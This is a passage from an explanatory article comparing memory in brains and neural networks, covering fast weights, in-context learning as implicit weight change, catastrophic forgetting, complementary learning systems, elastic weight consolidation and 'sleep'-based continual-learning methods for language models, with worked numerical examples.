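This type of attention is called linear attention. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that, apart from a scaling step, it matches a design from the early 1990s. In that design, a network with slow weights, trained by gradient descent, learns to rewrite the fast weights of another network as it runs. In 1981, Christoph von der Malsburg had already described connections that change quickly with context.

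Unlike the list of keys and values, the matrix has a fixed size, and it can store only as many associations without interference as its keys have dimensions. If a third token arrives in the example with a key of (0.6, 0.8) and a value of (5, 0), a query of (1, 0) no longer returns the first token's value of (2, 1). It returns (5, 1), because the new key overlaps with the old one. An ordinary transformer avoids this by storing every key and value separately, so its memory use grows with each token. Softmax also reduces interference by concentrating the output on the best matches.

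Simple addition is also a poor way to update a fact. If the key (1, 0) first goes with (2, 1) and later with (4, 1), the matrix adds the two values and returns (6, 2). Schlag and colleagues instead add the difference between the new value and the one the matrix currently returns, scaled by a rate that the network sets for each token. With a rate of 1, the matrix returns (4, 1). This rule has the same error-correcting form as the gradient rule for a single unit, and it runs in the network's activity while the slow weights stay frozen. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, a 2025 language model, uses a descendant of this rule in three out of every four layers.

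The derivation weakens the objection that the hippocampus stores episodes in synapses and a transformer only in activations. Linear attention can store episodes in a matrix that acts like a set of synapses, and so do the memory models in both hippocampal comparisons. CMR links words to contexts by adding outer products, as Ji-An and colleagues point out, and the model that Whittington and colleagues started from is also Hebbian. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* argues that such matrices add a timescale of learning between fixed weights and passing activity, which artificial networks have lacked as models of the brain.

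Mathematically, the context can act as a set of connections, but there are still reasons not to treat fast weights as synapses. Most language models use softmax attention in at least some layers, where no fixed matrix can exactly replace the list of keys and values. Even in linear attention, the matrix starts empty in each new session, whereas a synapse in the hippocampus can stay strengthened for days after the event.

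### A context written as a change in the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a similar identity that also holds for attention with softmax. In a transformer, an attention layer sends its output to an ordinary layer of units with fixed weights, and the context changes what these units receive. They showed that, for any given token, a suitable change in the units' weights would have exactly the same effect as the context.

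Let a be what attention sends for the token without the context, and let δ be what the context adds. The fixed weights form a matrix W. The smallest change to W that replaces the context is

ΔW = (W × δ) × aᵀ / |a|²

where |a|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a.

Suppose two units each take two inputs. The first has the weights 0.5 and 0.2 from earlier examples, and the second has weights of 1 and −1. Without the context, attention sends them (2, 1), and they produce 1.2 and 1. The context adds (1, 0), so attention sends (3, 1), and the units produce 1.7 and 2.

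To get the same result without the context, we multiply W by the added part, which gives (0.5, 1). Multiplying this by (2, 1) and dividing by 2² + 1² = 5 gives a change of 0.2 and 0.1 for the first unit's weights, and 0.4 and 0.2 for the second's. The new weights are 0.7 and 0.3 for the first unit, and 1.4 and −0.8 for the second. With the original input of (2, 1), they produce 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and 1.4 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 2, exactly as the context did. The second row of changes is twice the first, so the matrix of changes has a rank of one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

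Real transformer layers also add their input to their output, so the full formula must change one more set of fixed numbers. The researchers tested the formula in a ten-layer transformer that had learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its context. The transformer's outputs with the context matched its outputs with the altered weights instead to within about one part in a million.

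The altered weights work for only one token. Suppose another token makes attention send (1, 2), and the context again adds (1, 0). With the context, the original weights produce 1.4 and 0. Without it, the altered weights produce 1.3 and −0.2. To get the right answer, we would have to change the original weights by 0.1 and 0.2 for the first unit and by 0.2 and 0.4 for the second. A person who learns a fact changes their synapses once and can use the fact in many situations, but these weights need a different change for each token.

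Dherin and colleagues call these weight changes implicit because the model runs with its original weights throughout, and clearing the context window removes the effect. The identity also holds for a network with random weights, which cannot learn anything useful from its context. It shows that we can describe the effect of a context as a change in weights, but it does not explain why only some networks produce useful changes.

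The paper also describes the changes as gradient descent, with one step per added token. The researchers acknowledge that almost any series of changes fits that description under a suitable measure of error. Their comparison with real fine-tuning on the same examples is better evidence. The implied changes and fine-tuning reduced the model's errors at a similar rate, and the changes pointed in similar directions. The researchers also show that, with specially chosen weights and linear attention, the context has exactly the same effect as one step of gradient descent on its examples. That supports Karpathy's guess that a network could run a small gradient descent inside its layers, but the test network had learned a simple mathematical task, not language.

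Because the implied weight change differs for every token, Dherin and colleagues looked for one fixed change that would work approximately for all of them. They calculated the exact changes for up to 100 sample tokens and found the single change that fit them best. In a one-layer transformer, using more samples brought the effect of this fixed change closer to that of the real context, including on tokens it had not been fitted to. Unlike the implied changes, a fixed one could stay in the weights after the context was gone. *Cortex* (2026) has the same aim and tries to write what a language model gains from its context into its weights.

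## Why do neural networks forget when they learn something new, and how do brains avoid it?

Lasting changes to a network's weights can damage what those weights already stored. In an artificial network, this catastrophic forgetting can be sudden and nearly total. People forget too, but learning Spanish rarely makes someone unable to speak French.

### Two tasks and one shared weight

A simple example is a unit with three inputs, whose weights all start at zero. In task A the inputs are (3, 1, 0) and the right answer is 1. In task B they are (3, 0, 1) and the right answer is 0. The tasks share only the first input.

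Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so training on task A until the error disappears gives weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the unit outputs 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 1. When training on task B starts, the unit outputs 0.9, which is far too high. Gradient descent removes this error mainly by lowering the shared weight, because the shared input is the largest. The weights end at 0.03, 0.1 and −0.09. The unit now gets task B right, but on task A it outputs 3 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.19 instead of 1.

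The unit could have learned both tasks, since weights of 0, 1 and 0 solve both. But training on task B did not use the error on task A, so nothing pushed the weights toward a solution to both. If training alternates between the tasks, the error on A shrinks by about a fifth in each round and falls below 1% after 22 rounds.

The damage depends on how much the inputs overlap. We measure overlap by multiplying each input for A by the matching input for B, adding the results and dividing by the product of the two sets' lengths as vectors. Here the overlap c is 9/10. When the right answer for B is 0, learning B removes c², or 81%, of the unit's answer on A. An overlap of 0.1 would remove only 1%. Overlap is also useful, because a network can apply what it learned about robins to sparrows only if both activate many of the same units. The theorist Stephen Grossberg called the general problem the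 stability-plasticity dilemma. In Neuronline's *How models clarify our understanding of the brain*, he describes it as the question of why fast learning does not force fast forgetting.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. They gave a network a memory test that psychologists had already given to people. Participants learned a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then a list that gave the same first words new partners, such as "locomotive" and "banana". People gradually lost the first list as they practiced the second, but could still recall more than half of it at the end. The network lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single answer right on the second, according to McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*.

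Later work has found forgetting well beyond such lists. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that a network's width, the number of examples and stopping training early all affect forgetting, but that none of them can eliminate it alone. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that networks forget even when the training data stay the same, because every update changes weights that earlier examples had set. It also found that a moderate amount of forgetting made learning more efficient. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) found that when language models continue pretraining on new text, the concepts they learn most strongly also tend to fade most in later training. Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that larger pretrained models forgot much less than small ones when they learned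 new tasks.

### The patient H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and some neighboring tissue from both sides of 27-year-old Henry Molaison's brain to treat his severe epilepsy. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the case in 1957. H.M. was still intelligent and remembered his distant past, but he had lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation.

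H.M. could still learn some things slowly. Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, and he improved over several days although he did not remember practicing. This is a reason to be careful with the comparison in *Nested Learning* between a deployed language model and a patient with amnesia, because a model with frozen weights lacks the slow learning that still changed H.M.'s brain.

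Damage to the hippocampus can erase recent memories while sparing older ones. In some patients, the loss extends back 15 years or more, but memories from before then survive. Animals show the same pattern over shorter periods. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of being shocked in a particular place showed no fear of that place afterward, while rats that had the operation later still feared it. Monkeys were badly impaired on choices they had learned two or four weeks before surgery, but not on choices they had learned earlier.

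McClelland and colleagues concluded that a memory gradually changes its form or location and stops depending on the hippocampus, because fading alone would leave older memories weaker. Neuroscientists call this process systems consolidation, and the 1995 paper set out to explain why it should take so long.

### Why a slow learner needs mixed examples

According to complementary learning systems theory, the neocortex learns slowly because it has to find patterns across many experiences. A learner could estimate how likely a bird is to fly by counting each bird that flies as 1 and each that doesn't as 0. Like the unit that tracked a lever's payouts, it would correct a fixed fraction of its error, ε, after each observation. If nine birds in ten fly and the estimate is 0.9, a single ostrich lowers it to 0.45 when ε is 0.5, but only to 0.891 when ε is 0.01. Over many birds, the estimate is typically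 off by about 0.17 when ε is 0.5 and 0.02 when ε is 0.01. A network with many layers has another reason to learn slowly, because the best value for each weight depends on all the others. Early in training, when the other weights are still poor, the error signals are weak and noisy.

The researchers illustrated this with a network that David Rumelhart had designed. It received the name of a living thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and learned to complete the statement with "grow", "move" and "fly". Training mixed all the facts. After 25 passes through them, the network's internal pattern for an oak was closer to its pattern for a canary than to its pattern for a pine. By 200 passes it had separated plants from animals, and by 500 it had sorted them into trees, flowers, birds and fish. Children's concepts also develop from broad distinctions to finer ones.

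This organization made new learning easier. When the researchers mixed one new fact, that a sparrow is a bird, in with the old facts, the network placed sparrows near robins and canaries. It then correctly predicted that sparrows have everything robins and canaries have in common, although nobody had taught it those facts.

### Teaching a network about penguins

The researchers next taught the trained network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. In one version, which they called focused learning, they repeatedly presented only the penguin facts. In the other, they mixed the penguin facts with continued practice on everything the network had already learned. Both versions used the same learning rate.

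With focused learning, the network learned about the penguin much sooner, but it also began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. Its answers about other birds worsened the most, while its answers about fish improved slightly because fish can do everything a penguin can. With mixed practice, the network needed many more presentations of the penguin, but it learned the exception with barely any damage to its other knowledge.

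McClelland and colleagues thought that focused learning could harm real brains too. They cited findings by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich that constantly repeating one movement made neurons in the sensory cortex respond less distinctly. Affected people and monkeys lost control of the limb, a condition called focal dystonia, and varied exercises helped them recover. The 1995 paper relied on a personal communication for this. The parallel is suggestive, but the neurons lost fine distinctions rather than stored facts, so it is not evidence that brains forget facts the way the network did.

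### A fast store and replay

An animal can't always wait for slow, mixed practice. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland's 2016 update of the theory, gives the example of an animal that meets a lion at a watering hole. The animal should avoid the place after that one encounter. But if the neocortex changed enough to store this in one step, it could damage what the animal knew about harmless species.

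On this theory, the hippocampus solves the problem by storing the event separately. It gives each event its own pattern of activity, with few neurons active in each pattern. In an area where 20% of neurons are active at a time, two unrelated patterns overlap by about 0.2, so by the c² rule, learning one would remove about 4% of the other. If only 1% are active, the loss is about 0.01%. Strengthened synapses among the active neurons allow part of the event, such as the sight of the watering hole, to bring back the rest. But because the hippocampus keeps similar events apart, it cannot easily learn what they have in common, so it could not replace the neocortex.

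Replay connects the two systems. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus reactivates recent events and sends them to the neocortex, which adjusts its synapses a little each time. Replay mixes new events with others, as in the successful penguin simulation, and the neocortex gradually becomes able to recall the new events without the hippocampus.

Some evidence for replay already existed when the theory appeared. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal cells at once in rats. Cells that had fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it slept afterward, but not in the sleep before. The shared firing during sleep happened during sharp waves, bursts of activity that last about a tenth of a second.

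Later experiments interfered with the bursts. In *Forgetting in Brains and Machines*, Gido van de Ven (2026) describes a study that used light to silence hippocampal cells during these bursts in mice that had just explored an enclosure. When the mice returned, the groups of cells that had fired together on the first visit were less likely to do so again, and the effect was larger for a new enclosure than for a familiar one. Kumaran and colleagues cite another mouse experiment in which blocking the output of one part of the hippocampus after learning reduced the bursts and impaired consolidation. These results show that replay helps stabilize memories, but not that it does so by mixing old and new examples, which is the part of the theory that addresses catastrophic forgetting.

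Replay also seems to change what people remember. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists uncover a possible trade-off in how the hippocampus replays new memories*, reports a brain imaging study in which replay during rest favored general themes over specific details. This fits the idea that replay trains a slow learner to find patterns, and could explain why people sometimes confidently remember things that did not happen.

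A difficulty for the theory is that the neocortex needs practice on old knowledge as well as new, while the hippocampus mostly replays recent events. Everyday life supplies some of the old examples, since people keep seeing ordinary birds, and replay may not need to cover all the rest. Van de Ven reports that networks can retain an old task by replaying just a few samples, because remembering something is easier than learning it. *Solving algorithm 'amnesia' reveals clues to how we learn* (2022) describes a finding by McNaughton and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, that a network could concentrate its practice on old items that resemble the new one. To learn about penguins, the network would need to review birds and fish but could mostly skip trees.

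Kumaran, quoted by R&D World, says the theory inspired part of the DeepMind network that learned to play Atari video games. The network stores recent moments of play in a buffer and trains on them in mixed order, so that one stretch of a game does not dominate its learning.

Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) built a closer imitation in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*. Their network saw handwritten digits in five stages, two digits at a time. A slow part learned to compress images into short codes and redraw them, and a fast part stored the codes of a small sample. At each later stage, random noise prompted the fast part to return stored codes. The slow part turned these into practice images, which were mixed in equal numbers with images of the new digits. After the last stage, a separate program correctly recognized 89.71% of the redrawn test images, compared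 with 67.75% for a network without the fast part and 95.55% for one trained on all ten digits at once. This shows that the arrangement works on handwritten digits, which are among the easiest material in machine learning.

### Facts that fit what is already known

The strongest challenge to the 1995 version came from a 2007 experiment by Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues. They trained rats for weeks to match flavors with places in an arena where they could dig for more of the same food. Once the rats knew six pairs, they learned two new ones in a single trial, and they still remembered the new pairs after the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. According to the theory, consolidation should have taken weeks, but it took at most two days. The rats did still need the hippocampus to learn the pairs.

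Kumaran and colleagues accepted the finding and revised the theory. In new simulations, Rumelhart's network quickly learned facts that were consistent with its earlier training. Only facts that contradicted that training, like those about the penguin, caused interference. Gradient descent changes weights in proportion to error, so a new bird that flies and has feathers requires little change once the network has linked its name to other birds.

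In the revised theory, the neocortex learns slowly only when new material does not fit existing knowledge. This version is more accurate but harder to test, because researchers must decide in advance what counts as fitting. An animal that quickly stored an arbitrary fact in the neocortex, and kept it after losing the hippocampus, would be evidence against it.

The update also widened the role of replay. Replay can favor rewarding or surprising events, so the neocortex does not have to learn from events in proportion to how often they happen. An animal that meets one lion and a hundred harmless antelopes might replay the lion more often than all the antelopes.

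Others doubt that two systems are necessary. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (Hewson, Sloman and Dubova, 2024) suggests that storing individual episodes conflicts with learning general rules because capacity is limited. In its simulations, a single network with more capacity than the task required could learn and remember both. Larger pretrained models also forget less, which is consistent with this explanation. However, H.M.'s surgery destroyed one kind of learning and spared another, which is hard to explain if the brain has only one memory system. The simulations are therefore better evidence that an artificial system may not need two stores than that the brain lacks them.

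### Making important weights harder to change

Engineers can also protect old knowledge without storing or replaying any examples. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed elastic weight consolidation, which makes weights resist change much as synaptic consolidation stabilizes synapses. When a network that has learned task A begins to learn task B, it minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

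Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how important the weight was for task A by measuring how strongly small changes in it would alter the network's answers. λ sets how much old knowledge counts relative to new. In effect, a spring attaches each weight to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that were more important for task A.

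For the three-weight unit, F is the square of each input in task A, which gives 9, 1 and 0. The shared weight has the stiffest spring, and the weight used only in task B has none. Gradient descent therefore lowers that weight to −0.9 and leaves the other two unchanged, which solves both tasks.

| Training after task A | Weights (shared, A, B) | Answer on A (should be 1) | Answer on B (should be 0) |
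|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30, 0.10, 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Task B alone | 0.03, 0.10, −0.09 | 0.19 | 0 |
| A and B alternately | 0.16, 0.53, −0.47 | 1 | 0 |
| Task B with elastic weight consolidation | 0.30, 0.10, −0.90 | 1 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on ten Atari games and on a series of digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. The method preserved old skills much better than ordinary training did, but on the games, a single network trained this way had a lower combined score than ten networks that each learned one game.

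The method penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it discourages some combinations of changes that would be harmless. If the shared weight fell from 0.3 to 0.2 and A's own weight rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the unit would still output 1 on task A, but the formula would penalize both changes. As protected tasks accumulate, the network has less and less freedom to learn.

Later tests showed a more serious limit of elastic weight consolidation. In 2019 van de Ven and Andreas Tolias compared methods on handwritten digits that the network learned two at a time. When the network was told which pair a test image came from, elastic weight consolidation scored about 99%, compared with about 87% for no protection. When the network had to choose among all ten digits without this hint, elastic weight consolidation scored about 20%, no better than an unprotected network, which could recognize only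 the last two digits. Networks that replayed generated images of the old digits scored above 90% on this harder test.

This happens because the network never saw a 0 and a 9 in the same stage, so earlier training never taught it to tell them apart. Protecting the old weights can't preserve a distinction they never contained, whereas replay trains the network on old and new digits together. This evidence suggests that the systems part of consolidation can teach distinctions that the synaptic part cannot.

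Brains may still use both. MIT's *Finding some stability in adaptable brains* reports that Mark Harnett's group found that some synapses in the mouse visual system stop changing after the animals' first weeks of visual experience. In mice raised in the dark, the same synapses never stabilized. Unlike in elastic weight consolidation, the synapses stabilized without an outside program marking the end of a task.

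### Protecting one branch of a neuron at a time

A neuron could also keep old and new learning on different dendrites. Onasch, Miehl and colleagues simulated networks of spiking neurons with several dendritic branches each (*Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*, *Neuron*, 2026). Inhibitory neurons controlled which branches could change in a given context and shielded the others.

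SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from a research cluster in Munich, reports that the simulated neurons formed assemblies, which are groups of strongly connected neurons that are active together and may store a memory. One neuron could belong to several assemblies through different dendritic branches, so learning a new assembly did not erase the old ones. Part of an assembly's usual input was enough to reactivate the whole assembly. The researchers also paired sounds with pictures that the network could not tell apart by sight alone, and an area that received both signals learned to distinguish the pictures.

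In the three-weight unit, the mechanism would give the shared input a separate weight for each task, each on its own branch, and let only one of those weights change at a time. This would remove the interference, but the network would need a reliable signal of which context it is in, and learning on one branch would not automatically improve what another branch has learned.

Nobody has tested the mechanism in animals, and it still needs experimental confirmation (The Transmitter, *How brains prevent 'catastrophic forgetting'*, 2026). Some findings make it more plausible. Wright and colleagues found that synapses on different dendrites of the same neuron follow different learning rules, and Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, reports hippocampal recordings in which dendrites acted independently of the cell body. Neither study examined whether inhibition protects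 old memories. Researchers could test this by blocking the inhibition while an animal learns a second task, then checking its memory of the first.

### Do people and networks forget in the same way?

*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) says that healthy people rarely lose important information just because they learned something new. This is true of major skills, but the word-pair experiments show that learning a new list makes people forget some of an old one. Comparisons that give people and networks the same tasks are more informative.

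In 2018 Timo Flesch, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues had people learn which trees would grow in each of two gardens. The trees varied in leafiness, which mattered in one garden, and branchiness, which mattered in the other. People who practiced one garden at a time did better on a final mixed test than people who switched between gardens at random. Standard neural networks did better when the gardens were mixed during training, and forgot the first garden's rule when they then trained on the second alone.

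The pattern of people's errors suggested that blocked practice helped them keep the two rules separate, especially if they already tended to see the trees as varying in two distinct ways. Networks forgot less when they first learned the general structure of the tree pictures, without any rules. So part of the human advantage in this task may come from what people already know. Russin and colleagues' networks, which learned better from blocked practice after the right kind of pretraining, also support this interpretation.

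In 2025 Eleanor Holton, Summerfield and colleagues reported a closer match between people and neural networks. Both learned one task, then another, and then returned to the first. When the tasks were similar, both learned the second one faster but did worse on the first when they returned to it. When the tasks were very different, both showed a smaller speedup on the second task and a smaller drop in performance on the first.

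Some people, whom the researchers called "lumpers", also transferred more knowledge between tasks but suffered more interference, while "splitters" avoided interference but transferred less. The researchers could produce both types in networks by using training that encouraged either shared or separate internal patterns for the two tasks. The trade-off therefore seems to come from sharing itself, as in the three-weight unit, and not from a defect specific to artificial networks. But similar behavior does not prove that people's synapses change by anything like gradient descent, and the experiments were much shorter than the time people take to learn real skills.

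Forgetting can also mean different things in brains and neural networks. Disabled World's *Forgetting May Be a Form of Learning, Study Finds* (2023) describes a mouse study by Tomás Ryan's group at Trinity College Dublin, which found that apparently forgotten memories were still stored in groups of brain cells but had become inaccessible. When a network forgets a task, the weights themselves have changed. Some traces of the task may remain, such as the unchanged weight of 0.1 that belongs to task A, and can make relearning faster.

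### Temporary forgetting

Replay usually leaves a network able to do both tasks by the end of training, but performance can drop along the way. Van de Ven, Tinne Tuytelaars and colleagues tested networks continuously during training and found that performance on the old task fell sharply when the new one began, then recovered, a pattern they call the stability gap. It appeared even when the network kept training on all of its old data.

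The same thing happens in the three-weight unit. Suppose it has learned task A and then trains on A and B together in small steps. At first only task B produces an error, and correcting it lowers the shared weight. The answer on A falls from 1 to about 0.64 before the error on A is large enough to push the weights back. The answer eventually returns to 1. If the weights had moved in a straight line from their starting values to their final ones, the answer on A would have stayed at 1 throughout. Van de Ven reports that such a path also exists in larger networks, but gradient descent does not follow it.

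A temporary lapse could be dangerous in a system that has to keep working while it learns, and an attacker who could choose its training data might cause one deliberately. More replay does not prevent these lapses, so van de Ven thinks engineers need to change how the weights are updated. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) tries this with a method based on the brain's chemical signals. The method reduced the lapses by adjusting how strongly units respond when the network is uncertain.

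Researchers at the University of Groningen and KU Leuven have searched the scientific literature for signs that people also have a stability gap, according to the University of Groningen's *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* (November 2026), a Dutch news report. They published their work in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and think this kind of forgetting in networks may help explain how human brains learn. Northwestern University's *Forgetting may be a crucial step to remembering later* (2024) reports that people have brief lapses after learning something. This looks similar but is probably a different phenomenon, because the lapses do not depend on a new, competing task.

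In a March 2026 lecture, van de Ven outlined a direct test of whether people briefly get worse at an old task while learning a new one, and treated the answer as unknown. People would master one task, then practice it together with a new one, and researchers would test the old task early in the mixed practice as well as at the end. Most experiments on human memory test only before and after, so they could easily miss a short dip. A dip would suggest that the brain's learning, like gradient descent, disturbs old knowledge before restoring it. If there were no dip, the brain would have some way to avoid one, which replay does not do in artificial networks.

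## Do methods modelled on sleep and consolidation let language models keep learning?

Several groups have tried to store what a language model reads after release in its weights, using something like the brain's transfer of memories from hippocampus to neocortex. Ali Behrouz, Vahab Mirrokni and colleagues at Google Research have taken the idea furthest. In 2025 they published a design called Hope, whose weights keep changing during use, and in 2026 they added periods of "sleep".

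### Blocks that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* introduces the Hope architecture and likens a deployed language model to a patient with amnesia. The Google team argues that the model can't form lasting memories because parts of a transformer change at two extreme rates. The attention layers take in every new token, while the layers between them, which hold much of what the model learned in pretraining, never change after release.

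Hope fills the gap between these extremes. It replaces each ordinary layer with a chain of blocks, and each block has its own chunk size, C, the number of tokens it waits between updates. With a constant step size η, the rule for a block's weights θ is

θ (new) = θ (old) − η × (sum of the error signals from the last C tokens), if the token count is a multiple of C

θ (new) = θ (old), otherwise

The error signal is usually the gradient of the network's error in predicting the next token. Suppose three blocks have chunk sizes of 1, 2 and 4, the step size is 0.1, and we follow one weight in each block, with each weight starting at 1.0. For simplicity, all three receive the same error signals, although real blocks would each calculate their own.

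| After token | Error signal | Weight in fast block (C = 1) | Weight in middle block (C = 2) | Weight in slow block (C = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After the third token, the fast weight has changed with the recent text, while the slow weight still has its old value. The team expects this to reduce forgetting, because a slower block should keep knowledge that a fast block loses, and training can pass it back. At the fourth token, however, all three blocks change at once and no copy of the old value remains. In a later paper, the team acknowledges that catastrophic forgetting can still happen when the update times coincide.

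Developers could copy the layers of an existing transformer into the blocks instead of training such a model from scratch, and use the step sizes to control how far each block drifts from its starting point.

The biological motivation for the different speeds is brain waves. Fast gamma waves, at 30 to 150 cycles a second, accompany sensory processing, and slow waves, at 0.5 to 8 cycles a second, accompany memory consolidation. But these frequencies describe how groups of neurons fire together, not how often their synapses change. Synaptic changes are a better precedent, because some fade within seconds and others last for months.

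### What happens while the model sleeps

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) argue that Hope imitates only the consolidation that happens while a person is awake. It only postpones forgetting, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same number of weights. Their sleep phase adds weights, moves knowledge into them, and then trains the model on material it has written.

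For example, a model might have a fast block that updates every 1,000 tokens and a slower one that updates every 10,000. After 1,000 tokens the fast block is due for an update, so the model stops reading and goes to sleep. It calculates the update but does not apply it yet.

The model then unlocks an "expert" in the slower block. An expert is a set of weights that a small routing network switches on for only some inputs. This one is low-rank, meaning it consists of two thin matrices instead of one large square one. In a layer 4,096 units wide, a full matrix would have about 16.8 million weights, whereas two thin ones with an inner width of 64 have about half a million.

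Next, the method trains a student version of the model to match the predictions of a teacher version. The teacher is the model before the update. The student has the fast block's update and the new expert in its slower block, but no longer has the temporary experts that the fast block had collected. Training adjusts only the new expert, so it cannot damage older knowledge in the other weights. The two models generate the practice text themselves, without outside data.

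Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained this way had the knowledge but used it poorly, so they added a reward. The student receives the beginning of a text that the teacher wrote and has to continue it. One part of the reward is 1 if a separate model judges that the student's version means the same as the teacher's, and 0 if not. The other part is higher when fewer single-token edits would turn the student's version into the teacher's. For example, a 20-token text that needs 5 edits earns 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. A text that needs too many edits earns 0 for this part.

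At the end of this stage, the model applies the update it had held back and switches on the new expert. After ten such sleeps, the slower block reaches its own update and passes its knowledge to the next block in the same way. The slowest block has no next block to pass its experts to, so they accumulate. The team suggests including the extra weights from the start and hiding them until they are needed, so a model that slept often enough would presumably run out of them.

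The second stage is "dreaming", in which the model writes practice material about something it has recently read. While it writes, the router also switches on a randomly chosen expert to bring in unrelated knowledge. The method keeps the pieces it predicts will change the weights most usefully, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. A piece gets a reward of 1 if its copy then does better on a test and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write pieces like those that were rewarded. This stage builds on SEAL, a 2025 method by Adam Zweiger and colleagues in which a language model learns to write its own training data. The reward depends on having a test, such as questions with known answers, although Behrouz and colleagues describe dreaming as free of human supervision.

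### Most of the gain on new facts comes from dreaming

The main test of the full method used SEAL's set-up, in which a model with about seven billion weights studies passages and then answers questions about them without access to the text. The test had two versions, one with a single passage and one with 200 passages and 974 questions.

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
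|---|---|---|
| Original model, which never saw the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without the random expert | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| Sleep without selecting the best dreams | 47.1% | 45.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

The full method gained 17 points on a single passage, but 13.2 of them disappeared when the researchers removed dreaming. Without dreaming, the stage that imitates memory transfer in deep sleep added only about four points. SEAL, which also has a model write its own practice material, came within three points of the full method without slow blocks or consolidation. Even the best version answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

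The evidence for the consolidation stage comes from tests in which a model learns several things in sequence. In one, models learned to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their pretraining. When a model that relied on its context window learned the languages one after the other, its scores fell most of the way back to their original level. Hope improved with each added stage of consolidation, and with three stages it came close to its scores from learning each language alone. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of the languages. Consolidation also helped Llama models with three and eight billion weights learn to sort texts into a growing number of categories, where it did better than elastic weight consolidation and Hope without sleep.

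These results are encouraging, but learning two languages is a small test for a system meant to learn for years. The team also tested whether models could find facts scattered through very long texts. Hope stayed accurate up to 10 million tokens, while the accuracy of the best rival small models dropped sharply after about one million. However, all the small models were fine-tuned for this benchmark and did much worse without it.

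Two other results provide little evidence about memory. On visual puzzles, a one-billion-weight model succeeded 80% of the time with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but the test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so the difference is 32 successes against 29. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, an eight-billion-weight model scored 79.2% with sleep, 76.6% with a similar method that adds no weights, and 73.8% before any of this training. Removing the new weights from the sleep method lowered its score by about one point on each of three contests. Behrouz and colleagues write that every component helped, but on the 2025 AIME the model did slightly better without the reward for matching meaning (69.2% against 69.0%).

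### How much of this comes from the brain?

| Step in the method | Brain process it cites | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks update at different intervals | Brain waves of different frequencies | Poorly, because waves are rhythms of firing |
| A new expert unlocks in the slower block | Growth of new connections | Partly, though brains also lose old connections as they grow new ones |
| The slower block learns what the faster one held | Replay from hippocampus to neocortex in deep sleep | Best of the set, since both involve gradual transfer by rehearsal |
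| The fast block discards its experts | Pruning of synapses | Poorly, because the brain prunes some connections and keeps others |
| A random expert joins in while the model dreams | Novel combinations of memories in dreams | Loosely, and removing it cost 1.5 points at most |
| Copies of the model train on separate dreams and take a test | None | The step comes from machine learning |

The closest match to the brain is also incomplete. The hippocampus keeps similar episodes apart, but Hope's fast block is the same kind of network as its slow block and learns by the same rule. The sleeping model protects old knowledge by freezing its old weights and training new ones, while the neocortex does so by mixing old knowledge with new examples.

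Biology supplied the general plan of a fast store, a slow store and rehearsal between them. Engineers have had that plan since the 1990s, and most of the measured gains came from techniques developed elsewhere in machine learning.

Methods called "sleep" can work differently. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), the model sleeps by running extra passes over the keys and values it has saved for a stretch of text, which improves its temporary memory without changing its weights. That paper also describes a method by Lee and colleagues in which the model turns recent context into fast weights before clearing its saved activations.

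### Turning a document into weights in one step

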